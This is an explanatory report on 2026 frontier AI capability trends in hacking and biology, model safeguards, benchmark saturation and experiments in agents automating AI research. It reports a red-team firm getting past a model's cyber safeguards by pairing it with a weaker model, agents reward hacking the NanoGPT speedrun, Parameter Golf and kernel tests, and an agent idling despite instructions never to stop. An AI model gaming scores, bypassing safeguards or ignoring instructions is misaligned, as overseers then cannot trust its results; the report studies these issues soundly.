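The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested frontier models since November 2023. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

AISI also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Over one year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos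 Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

For comparison, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for ordinary software engineering, using data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Models have therefore improved at hacking and software engineering at similar rates since late 2024, as one would expect if both draw on the same skills. But the rates could be similar for other reasons, and AISI's trend is based on a small number of models and, for many tasks, on experts' guesses about how long the work would take.

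Sudden jumps are better evidence than smooth trends that two abilities are linked, because fewer things could make both jump at once. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic's general index jumped with the same model. Later models have improved from that higher level at roughly the old pace, and Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking.

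Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6, a model from an earlier generation, far more in writing exploits than in general ability. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities that developers have since fixed. Within two hours per task, Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit for the intended flaw in 157 cases, while Opus 4.6 did so in 15.

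Part of the explanation may be that an attack can require many steps in sequence, and failing at one makes the whole attack fail. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, each of which succeeds or fails independently. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time will complete the attack about 4% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it about 36% of the time. A moderate general improvement can therefore take a model from rarely completing an attack to often completing it, which makes a general score a poor way to predict when that will happen.

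### Biology

The evidence from biology is weaker. According to the trade association techUK, AISI's trends report put models' knowledge of biology and chemistry well beyond PhD level. On a test of virology questions that include images, human experts averaged 22.1%, while Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September 2026. But Mythos 5 had already scored 59% and Opus 5 had scored 55%, so the newest model was not clearly better on this test, even though it was better at most other things. On an older version of the test, Opus 5 had scored higher than Mythos 5.

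Anthropic also asked specialists to work with Mythos 5.1 on harmful scenarios and rate its help from 0 to 4. Biologists gave it a median of 2, meaning that it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Those who had also tried Mythos 5 rated the new model no higher. No specialist has yet rated any Anthropic model as equal to a world-leading expert. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, overstated what its designs could do and gave figures that were guesses. People who knew enough to challenge the model caught these errors, but others carried them forward.

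Mythos 5.2, released in November, did somewhat better. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to plan a demanding scientific project. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who reviews each of these system cards on his blog, agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's higher danger threshold, the ability to replace scarce experts in developing new weapons. He is not convinced that this kind of testing would give advance warning of a model that reaches it.

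The lower threshold is the ability to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached this threshold, though it admits that it cannot be sure. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic also judges that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers. General progress has therefore probably brought some dangerous biological capability, but there is less reason to think that each new benchmark record adds more.

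One likely reason for the difference is the speed of feedback. An agent can run an exploit and find out within seconds whether it worked, but a biologist has to wait for laboratory results. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic printed in the system card, found the model especially strong on tasks with a clear measure of success and plentiful feedback. Hacking and most benchmarks fit that description much better than biology does.

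### Whether the scores overstate the danger

A high score on a hacking test could reflect memory instead of skill. Most of these tests use published vulnerabilities, and a model may have read how someone exploited them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own benchmark, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. All of these vulnerabilities were already public, so the score alone does not rule out that some were in the model's training data.

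Cheng and colleagues describe a cleaner test. It used 12 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and all 12 flaws came to light after the models' training data ended. In a simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all of them and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. The sample is small, and Cheng and his colleagues work for the company that makes the model, but memorization cannot explain the result. On another benchmark, the model built an exploit by a route that Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's makers, had considered and dismissed as too complex. Lee knew of no public information on the technique.

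A separate doubt is that some of these tests leave out defences. The main ExploitGym results come from runs with standard defences switched off. AISI's simulated company networks are small and undefended, and the model already has access when it starts. Mythos Preview took over one of these networks in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, but AISI does not infer from this how it would perform against a defended network. ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, keeps the defences on. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine through 21 of the flaws, while no other model that Cheng and colleagues tested in the standard set-up did so through any.

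Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations that were using Mythos Preview to secure their software, and found that the count was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that older models were already good at finding flaws and that the big advance was in exploiting them.

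Later models have again improved in both general capability and practical use. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures when his team scanned Firefox. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

Sceptics also point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched an early version of Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, and no cyber catastrophe followed. This is fair evidence that a high score does not lead straight to disaster, but it does little to show that the hacking ability is harmless. Ordinary crime can increase without a catastrophe, and defenders could use the new models to fix flaws before attackers reached them.

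### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic has sold the same model under two names since June 2026, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the latest pair in November. Anyone can use Fable. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields.

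Fable's safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and block some of them so that an older model answers instead. Opus 4.8 handles the blocked requests for high-risk cyber tasks, and Opus 5 handles those for biology research, most of which is blocked. With this screening, Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. So a company can sell a model with record scores while keeping most of the model's hacking ability from the public.

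Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 also support the claim that the ability to program and the ability to hack come together. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without safeguards. The company added safeguards to a model that could both program and hack, rather than offering a version that had learned only to program.

The screen's effectiveness depends partly on how hard it is to bypass. One outside firm spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, it got one with help from a second, weaker model, which supplied the decisive parts. The screen also does not cover other developers' models, and Cheng and colleagues expected in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

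Safeguards can lower benchmark scores too. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) pointed out a footnote in Anthropic's results for Terminal-Bench, a general coding benchmark. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1, although the two are the same model, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. A drop that large would be a serious disadvantage for a developer competing for first place on a leaderboard where one point separates the leaders.

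Anthropic has since loosened the screening. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic's stated aim in August was to reduce false alarms, and it considers the newest safeguards as robust as the previous ones. That may well be true, since a more accurate classifier would block fewer requests and protect just as well. But fewer blocks also please customers and raise benchmark scores, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much competition influenced the changes.

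### When a warning test becomes a target

Developers can use a test of a dangerous skill as they would any other benchmark. They can train a model on similar problems, keep whichever version scores best, or advertise the result. They have a commercial reason to do so, because customers pay for the same skill that worries governments. Anthropic sells a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, and in its June announcement it said Mythos 5 had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world".

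If a developer trains a model for a test of dangerous capabilities, a high score becomes harder to interpret as a warning. The model may have learned to hack better, so that the training helped create the danger the test was meant to detect. Or it may have learned only the quirks of the test, making the score a false alarm. Companies can also have a reason to want a low score, because a high one may require them to add safeguards that annoy customers.

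AI developers are closely connected to two of the main hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitGym. CyberGym has a public leaderboard. Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contributed to ExploitGym, which is used to test those companies' models. When Anthropic ran ExploitGym on Mythos 5.1, it used the same model to judge whether the exploits had used the intended flaw. None of this is evidence that anyone trained a model to beat the tests. The closest thing to such evidence is METR's view, about a test of AI research ability, that it was "plausible" that Anthropic had optimised its models' training for similar tasks.

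Models can also become too capable for a warning test to measure, even without any special training. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on both CyberGym and Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from four hacking contests, and Anthropic had dropped CyberGym from its system cards by September 2026. AISI's time horizons have the same problem. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks would take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI restricted how much text the model could process. Without the restriction, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

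This made it harder to judge Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it, which was when the information mattered most. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to measure the model at that time. Some observers concluded that GPT-5.5 was just as good at hacking, partly because both models scored near the top of the older tests. ExploitBench and ExploitGym revealed the gap between the two models the following month. Scores on the harder tests are already approaching the maximum. Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98.0% of the Firefox attempts, so even a far more capable successor could score only two percentage points higher.

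A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a certain level, but companies may doubt what the level means. In one of Anthropic's tests, models run simulated influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher danger level for manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but they allow a company to proceed after a model reaches a score that the company itself had set as a warning.

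## Experiments in which AI agents compete on benchmarks and rewrite themselves

The claim about automation is that AI systems speed up building, testing and improving other AI systems. In 2026 several groups tested this publicly by giving AI agents a small training task, a score to beat and enough computing power to run hundreds or thousands of experiments. The agents often improved on good human work, and a few set records, mostly by tuning and combining methods that people had already invented. An attempt to test whether an improved agent is also better at improving agents was inconclusive.

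### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, released a small program called autoresearch. It has three main files. One prepares the training text and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. Another contains the code that builds and trains a small language model, and the agent may change anything in it. The last holds instructions in plain English, which a person writes. The program then repeats these steps:

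1. The agent edits the training code, for example by changing the model's layout or the size of each learning step.
2. The computer trains the model from scratch for five minutes.
3. The scoring code measures how well the model predicts text it has not trained on.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the earlier version.

The five-minute time limit makes the experiments comparable. A bigger model may learn more from each step, but it completes fewer steps in that time, so the agent has to find changes whose benefits outweigh any extra time they take.

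Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that made training faster. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster. The second result matters more, because an agent that tries 700 changes on one small model will find some that help only that model or only seem to help.

Companies had automated parts of this work for years under the name AutoML. In the older methods, a person lists the settings that may change, and the program tries combinations chosen at random or by imitating evolution. A language model can instead rewrite any line of the code, read research papers and form a hypothesis about what might help. Karpathy called one of the older methods "totally useless by comparison".

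*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) used autoresearch to compare language models with older methods such as CMA-ES, which draws trial settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution toward the settings that scored best. When all the competitors had to choose from the same fixed list of settings, the older methods consistently won. The language models lost track of what earlier trials had shown. A hybrid, in which CMA-ES shared the position and shape of its distribution with a language model, did best of all, even when the language model was very small. When the agents could rewrite the code freely, only larger models could compete with the older methods. The advantage of an agent is therefore that it can make changes nobody listed in advance, though it may be worse than a decades-old algorithm at plain tuning.

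Kahn also points out that autoresearch is not self-improvement, because the agent modifies a different, much smaller model rather than itself. Karpathy nevertheless expects every frontier company to use the method. He imagines swarms of agents that tune small models and apply the most promising ideas to larger ones. That plan works only if gains on small models carry over to larger ones.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

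The best evidence on that question comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model starts with 124 million parameters. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the clock stops when the model's loss on held-out text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, falls to 3.28. Each record comes with its code, so the next entrant can build on it.

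METR analysed the contest in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. A METR researcher used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to help sort the records by originality. Shallow ideas, such as installing a newer library or adjusting a number, and moderate ones, which took some expertise to adapt, together made training about 21 times faster. Speed-ups multiply, so deeper ideas contributed a factor of only about 1.5. One contributor gained 30% largely by switching to a newly released library.

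This seems encouraging for automation, because agents are well suited to patient, unoriginal work. But much of the easy progress, a factor of 6.7, came from ideas that entrants imported directly from papers and libraries, and somebody had to do that research first. Imports and adaptations dominated the first 20 records, when entrants were catching up with published research. In the later records, a third of the ideas were new.

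The contest has also contributed at least one important idea to the rest of the field. The third record introduced Muon, an optimizer, which is the rule that decides how to adjust a model's parameters after each batch of training text. Muon evens out each adjustment so that a few strong directions do not dominate. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later adopted it. A contest on a toy model can therefore speed up the training of models near the frontier, although Muon is one idea out of 77 records and a person came up with it.

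Four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a human. METR rated the ideas behind all four as shallow or moderate. One agent noticed that the compiled code was silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR does not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because the four records look much like recent human ones. The builders did not disclose how many attempts failed, how much computing power they used or how closely people directed the work. The records therefore show that agents can contribute, but how efficiently they do so is unknown.

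### Agents against the human record

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, tested whether agents could reproduce known improvements from the contest, sometimes with hints that described the answer. By spring 2026, agents were looking for new improvements.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of such work. The company, which develops AI models and tools for automated research, entered a version of the contest that lets competitors change little besides the optimizer and its settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target, regardless of how long each step takes. Two agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Opus 4.7, carried out about 10,000 training runs. Claude Code's best version needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

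The agents relied heavily on human ideas. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. In the other phases, the agents took methods that people had recently posted, combined them and tuned the result. Claude Code found one of the most useful methods only because it stopped working and Prime Intellect had to restart it. It then looked at the newest human submissions and found the method there.

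Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also to stop the agents from breaking rules or fixating on one method. In its first run, Claude Code sat idle for about 22 hours after saying it had run out of ideas, despite instructions never to stop. The agents also tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped, and Codex ended some experiments too early to judge them fairly.

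In August, Prime Intellect ran a larger test without the human ideas. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs with 18 models on the same task, without internet access. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the best human entry by then was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726 after almost nine days, closing about 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

Prime Intellect made it harder this time to set a record by cheating or luck. An agent had to train its version eight times from random starting points it could not choose. A program outside the agent's control then checked that the average loss was slightly below the official target, by a margin that luck alone would achieve about once in a thousand attempts. A separate monitor audited the runs every hour and found no cheating.

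No run produced a fundamentally new method, and nearly all the models found similar ideas. The best models experimented more carefully. They repeated tests with borderline results, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier version, and removed parts that had stopped helping. When Fable 5 could find no single change that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. Weaker models often rejected an idea after one bad run, or because their own code had crashed. This care may be more valuable than it sounds, since human entrants to the speedrun also spend most of their time on ideas that fail.

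Other tests found much smaller gains. *NanoGPT-Bench*, from the AI company Intology, gave agents about 2.7 days without internet access to match five months of human work, and reports that they recovered only 9.3% of the human progress. The agents used most of their computing power on tuning and rarely tried to change the underlying algorithms. Some reasoned about such changes but then avoided making them.

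METR ran its own test in July 2026, giving each of six models up to $10,000 for computing and model use over five days. The agents started from record 78, when training took only about 86 seconds. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, each gain roughly equal to one or two human contributions.

METR used these results to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain, which METR valued at roughly $2,500. Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, at which either the model or a person would gain about 1.3%. The model would achieve more than a person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. At $10,000 per 1% gain, the horizon would be $14,400,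 and at $1,000 it would be $120.

| Test | Starting conditions | Resources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, May 2026 | Baseline, with access to people's latest ideas | Two weeks, about 10,000 runs | 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990 |
| Prime Intellect, August 2026 | Baseline, no internet | Up to nearly nine days per run on eight chips | 82% of the gap to the human record for the best model, 8% for GPT-5.5 |
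| *NanoGPT-Bench* | No internet | About 2.7 days on eight chips | 9.3% of five months' human progress |
| METR, July 2026 | Record 78 | Up to $10,000 over five days | Training 1–1.5% faster for the best two models |

These results are more consistent than they look, because access to others' work makes a large difference. GPT-5.5 reached about 2,950 steps in May, when it could use recent human methods and Claude Code's earlier results, but only 3,234 in August without the internet. The August run was much shorter, which explains part of the difference. But even in May, GPT-5.5's best result before it saw Claude Code's work was 3,296 steps.

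Results also depend on the starting point. An agent starting from a plain baseline can make large gains by applying methods in its training data, whereas one starting from record 78 has to improve code that many people have already optimised. METR found signs that models remembered later solutions when it started them from an older record. Closing 82% of the gap from a plain baseline could therefore require similar ability to improving record 78 by 1.5%.

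The length of the test also affects the result. After its first day, Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap, half of what it eventually achieved. Results also vary by luck, and two attempts by the same model typically ended 54 steps apart after a day. Prime Intellect usually made at least three attempts and continued only the best, so its figures reflect good attempts, and a typical one would do worse.

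All four tests suggest that agents are much better at catching up with human research than at extending it. This may change soon. The models in the August ranking closed between 7% and 82% of the gap, so results depend heavily on the model used, and the ranking leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

### Noise and reward hacking

The winner's curse also affects any loop that keeps whatever scores best. An agent that tries 100 useless changes and keeps the one that scores highest by chance will report an improvement that isn't real.

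In METR's experiment, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 both appeared to improve the training code, but the gains vanished when METR reran the final versions.

Agents also found real speed-ups that did not serve the contest's purpose. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. This saved a little time, but it depended so closely on the exact target that it would be of little use elsewhere. METR regards such changes as a form of reward hacking. The speedrun's maintainer was more forgiving, calling some of the techniques reasonable but too closely fitted to this test.

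The maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the agents' ideas, though these accounted for only 50–60% of the speed-up. He described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". His favourite was GPT-5.5's faster system for feeding text to the model, which the agent found by studying how long each step took.

OpenAI saw reward hacking spread from one agent to another during Parameter Golf, its eight-week contest. Competitors had to build the best language model they could with at most ten minutes of training, and the model and its code had to fit within 16 megabytes. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people, the vast majority of whom mentioned using AI agents.

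Agents made it easier to try unusual designs and easier for newcomers to enter, but many submissions were small variations on the leading entries. When an entry broke the rules and got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied it and kept building on the same invalid approach. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions, more than its staff could inspect, so it built an AI agent to flag suspicious ones for human review.

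Automation clearly sped up this contest, but it also produced work faster than people could check it. OpenAI could at least rerun every leading entry in minutes. Falling behind on checking would be far more serious if the submissions were changes to a powerful AI system.

OpenAI ran the contest partly to find promising researchers, and says that it succeeded. This links leaderboards to hiring more directly than general claims about attracting talent do.

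### AIDE², a loop that rewrites research agents

In autoresearch, the agent improves a small model but doesn't change itself. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that sells research agents, applied a similar loop to the agent in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (September 2026). Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent's harness, the code around the model that controls search, memory, tools and checks, but leaves the underlying models unchanged.

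AIDE² consists of one loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a set of tasks, such as training a model to make accurate predictions or improving a program for a scheduling problem. It edits its solution code, sees a public score and tries again until it has spent a fixed amount of money. It then submits one solution for each task, and the system scores it on data the agent never sees.

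The average of those hidden scores is the agent's grade. If agent *a* works on *n* tasks and its solutions get hidden scores *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, then

*g*(*a*) = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ)/*n*.

The agent attempts each task several times, and the system averages the results. Every agent has the same budget, so an agent can get a higher grade only by spending the money better.

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of the earlier research agents and rewrites the best one so far. The new version goes through the whole inner loop. If it gets a higher grade than the current best, the outer agent edits it next. Otherwise the system discards it.

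About a quarter of the rejected versions had beaten the current best on the public scores, so a loop without hidden scores from held-out data could have accepted them.

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs made progress, with two and four accepted rewrites.

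The accepted rewrites changed how the agent divided its effort. The original agent always tried to improve its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it produced descended from one early idea. The final version maintains five strategies and gives more attempts to those that have worked, while still occasionally trying the others. Every five steps, it also develops the best solution so far under a different strategy. It replaces the full history that the original agent put in each prompt with a short summary. This cut prompts to about a fiftieth of their former length on two of the tests and left more money for experiments.

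The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of only 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise, so some of the increase may be due to luck. They therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks they had not used to select rewrites. The final agent beat the original on all four. On a set of programming contest problems, its score rose from 1,536 to 1,790, far more than chance would explain.

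The comparison with Weco's commercial agent is less clear. On the same contest problems, the commercial agent scored 1,511, no better than the simple agent that the loop started from, so beating it there is a small achievement. On a benchmark of machine learning research, the final agent scored 19.9% and the commercial agent 19.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. The final agent did much better at improving a weather model, but that result comes from a single task with three attempts. The loop seems to have matched a good human-designed agent and perhaps surpassed it, which is impressive for eight days of unattended work.

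A better harness can also make up for a weaker model. With the final harness, Google's cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on the contest problems, while the much more capable Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original harness and the same budget. Fable 5 gained little from the new harness on a second benchmark, so the effect depends on the task. Still, a safety test that uses a simple harness may underestimate what the same model can do once somebody builds a better one.

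### Less reward hacking, and an inconclusive test of self-improvement

In a separate test, Srikanth and colleagues found that agents selected for high scores became less prone to cheating, although such selection might be expected to have the opposite effect. They asked the agents to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips, and let them measure each kernel's speed in isolation. They then put the kernels into programs that train complete models, and counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel had appeared more than 2% faster but either crashed in real use or kept less than half of the speed-up.

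By this measure, the rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, or from about 21 of the 38 cases to about 12. The rate for Weco's commercial agent was 39%, a difference of about three cases from the final agent, which could easily be due to chance.

The definition is also broad, because it covers kernels that fail in real use whether the agent exploited the test or made an honest mistake about how the kernel would behave elsewhere. The final agent's prompts include reminders that hidden data will decide its score and that it should prefer solutions that generalise. These reminders might explain the improvement, but Srikanth and colleagues did not test which rewrite caused it. During the run, the loop also found a scoring program that failed completely whenever a single test case crashed, and repaired it instead of exploiting it. These results are encouraging, but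 they come from a loop with hidden tests and a fixed selection rule. An agent that could see its final score or rewrite the rule would have more opportunity to cheat.

In recursive self-improvement, the improved system carries out the next round of improvement. The main AIDE² run does not quite fit that description, because the agents being improved, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash, never proposed the next changes. Weco's commercial agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all 99 proposals.

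Srikanth and colleagues gave the best agent from the first half of the run control of the outer loop and compared it with the commercial agent in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the commercial one. The improved agent reached its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive.

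The most important question the experiment leaves open is whether each improved agent is also better at producing the next one. If so, progress could accelerate, but if it is only better at the tasks, the loop would probably run out of easy changes, as ordinary engineering projects do. The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which shows no sign of acceleration.

### Whether agents can change how a model learns

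A better harness gets more out of an existing model, but to improve the next model, an agent would have to improve training. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this. They collected ten research projects, each with a working method for training or modifying a model. An agent had four hours on one chip to improve the method and could check its ideas on a quick test. The researchers then ran its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result on a test the agent had not had access to.

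All ten tasks share one scale. A model that has learned nothing useful scores 0, the project's existing method scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1.0. Across 290 attempts by six AI systems, the average score was 0.166, and the best system, Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 of the attempts, the agent made the project worse or produced nothing usable.

More than half of the submissions that changed anything kept the learning method and adjusted things such as how long to train. These scored 0.126 on average, compared with 0.226 for submissions that changed how the model learned, for example by giving it a different goal. Chi and colleagues warn that this does not prove the deeper changes caused the better scores, since stronger models attempted them more often. Agents also attempted them more often when they had more time to reason, from 8% of submissions at the lowest setting to 64% at the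 highest.

The scoring scale makes the agents look worse than they are. On some tasks, a score of 1.0 would require a model to predict every word of a text with certainty, which no method could achieve. One agent improved a method for shrinking a language model, reducing the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word) from 53.4 to about 13, but scored only 0.42. No human researchers attempted the tasks, so the low average is not evidence that agents are worse than people.

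Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look. Several agents got a perfect score on a puzzle task by replacing trial and error with examples of the best moves. This was sensible, but it works only where a program can already calculate the best move, and no such program exists for AI research.

The results from AIDE² and *AI4AI-Bench* are compatible. AIDE² had eight days and many graded attempts to improve code whose effects appeared quickly, while the agents in *AI4AI-Bench* had four hours to improve something that takes half a day to test properly. Both results fit the pattern from the speedrun, in which agents do best when they can try many small changes and learn from each.

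### From small models to frontier training

These experiments work because a failed run uses little compute. Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs in May used about 14,000 hours of chip time, an average of about 1.4 hours each. A company could not search that way with full-sized models. If each run cost a million dollars, 10,000 runs would cost $10 billion. METR notes that developers may have to spend millions before they know whether a new training method works at the frontier.

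Companies can test ideas on small models first, as Karpathy suggests, and this sometimes works, as it did with Muon. But some tricks help only small models, and METR cites research that found that the largest efficiency gains came from methods whose benefits grow with model size. A loop that keeps only changes that help a small model within five minutes could discard those methods.

Some other frontier research takes little compute to test, including ways to run a finished model faster and some of the training that follows the initial phase. Agents may speed up this work considerably, but research as a whole would speed up less. If this work takes up a fifth of a company's research time and agents make it ten times faster, total research time falls to 82% of what it was (0.8 + 0.02), so research as a whole becomes only about 22% faster.

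In every loop described so far, people also decided what counted as an improvement and wrote the test. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents could take over that job by asking them to design cheap tests that would rank AI models in the same order as 14 established benchmarks. The best agent's test put about 75% of pairs in the right order. Guessing would get 50%, and the highest possible score was 91% because the benchmarks sometimes disagreed with one another. A random sample of public questions, with quotas that people had set, got 68% and beat half of the eight tests that Zhang and colleagues could fully assess. The agents had only three hours, but a loop that got a quarter of its comparisons wrong would often keep changes that made the system worse.

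The public experiments support the claim about automation only for research with a quick and reliable score. Agents can already speed up such research, and the best of them can work on it for days with little help. Public tests could understate what happens inside frontier companies, which have stronger unreleased models, far more computing power and researchers who can direct the agents. METR's July test measured agents working alone, and METR thinks people and agents working together could achieve much more. Measuring that requires data from inside the companies, like the data METR used to estimate how much research at Anthropic had accelerated.

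## How much AI has sped up research inside AI companies

The most important measure for safety is how much sooner a frontier company's next model arrives when AI helps to build it. The most direct evidence comes from METR, which examined research at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

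METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the project for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use, and the computing power used to train models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

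The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to those models, so it had to work from Anthropic's records.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

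The interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Those assumptions matter because an index of this kind has no natural unit. A rise from 150 to 160 represents as much progress as a rise from 140 to 150 only under a particular spacing of easy and hard tasks. Under other assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

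The estimate also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. Newer internal models make that reading less plausible, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But when METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

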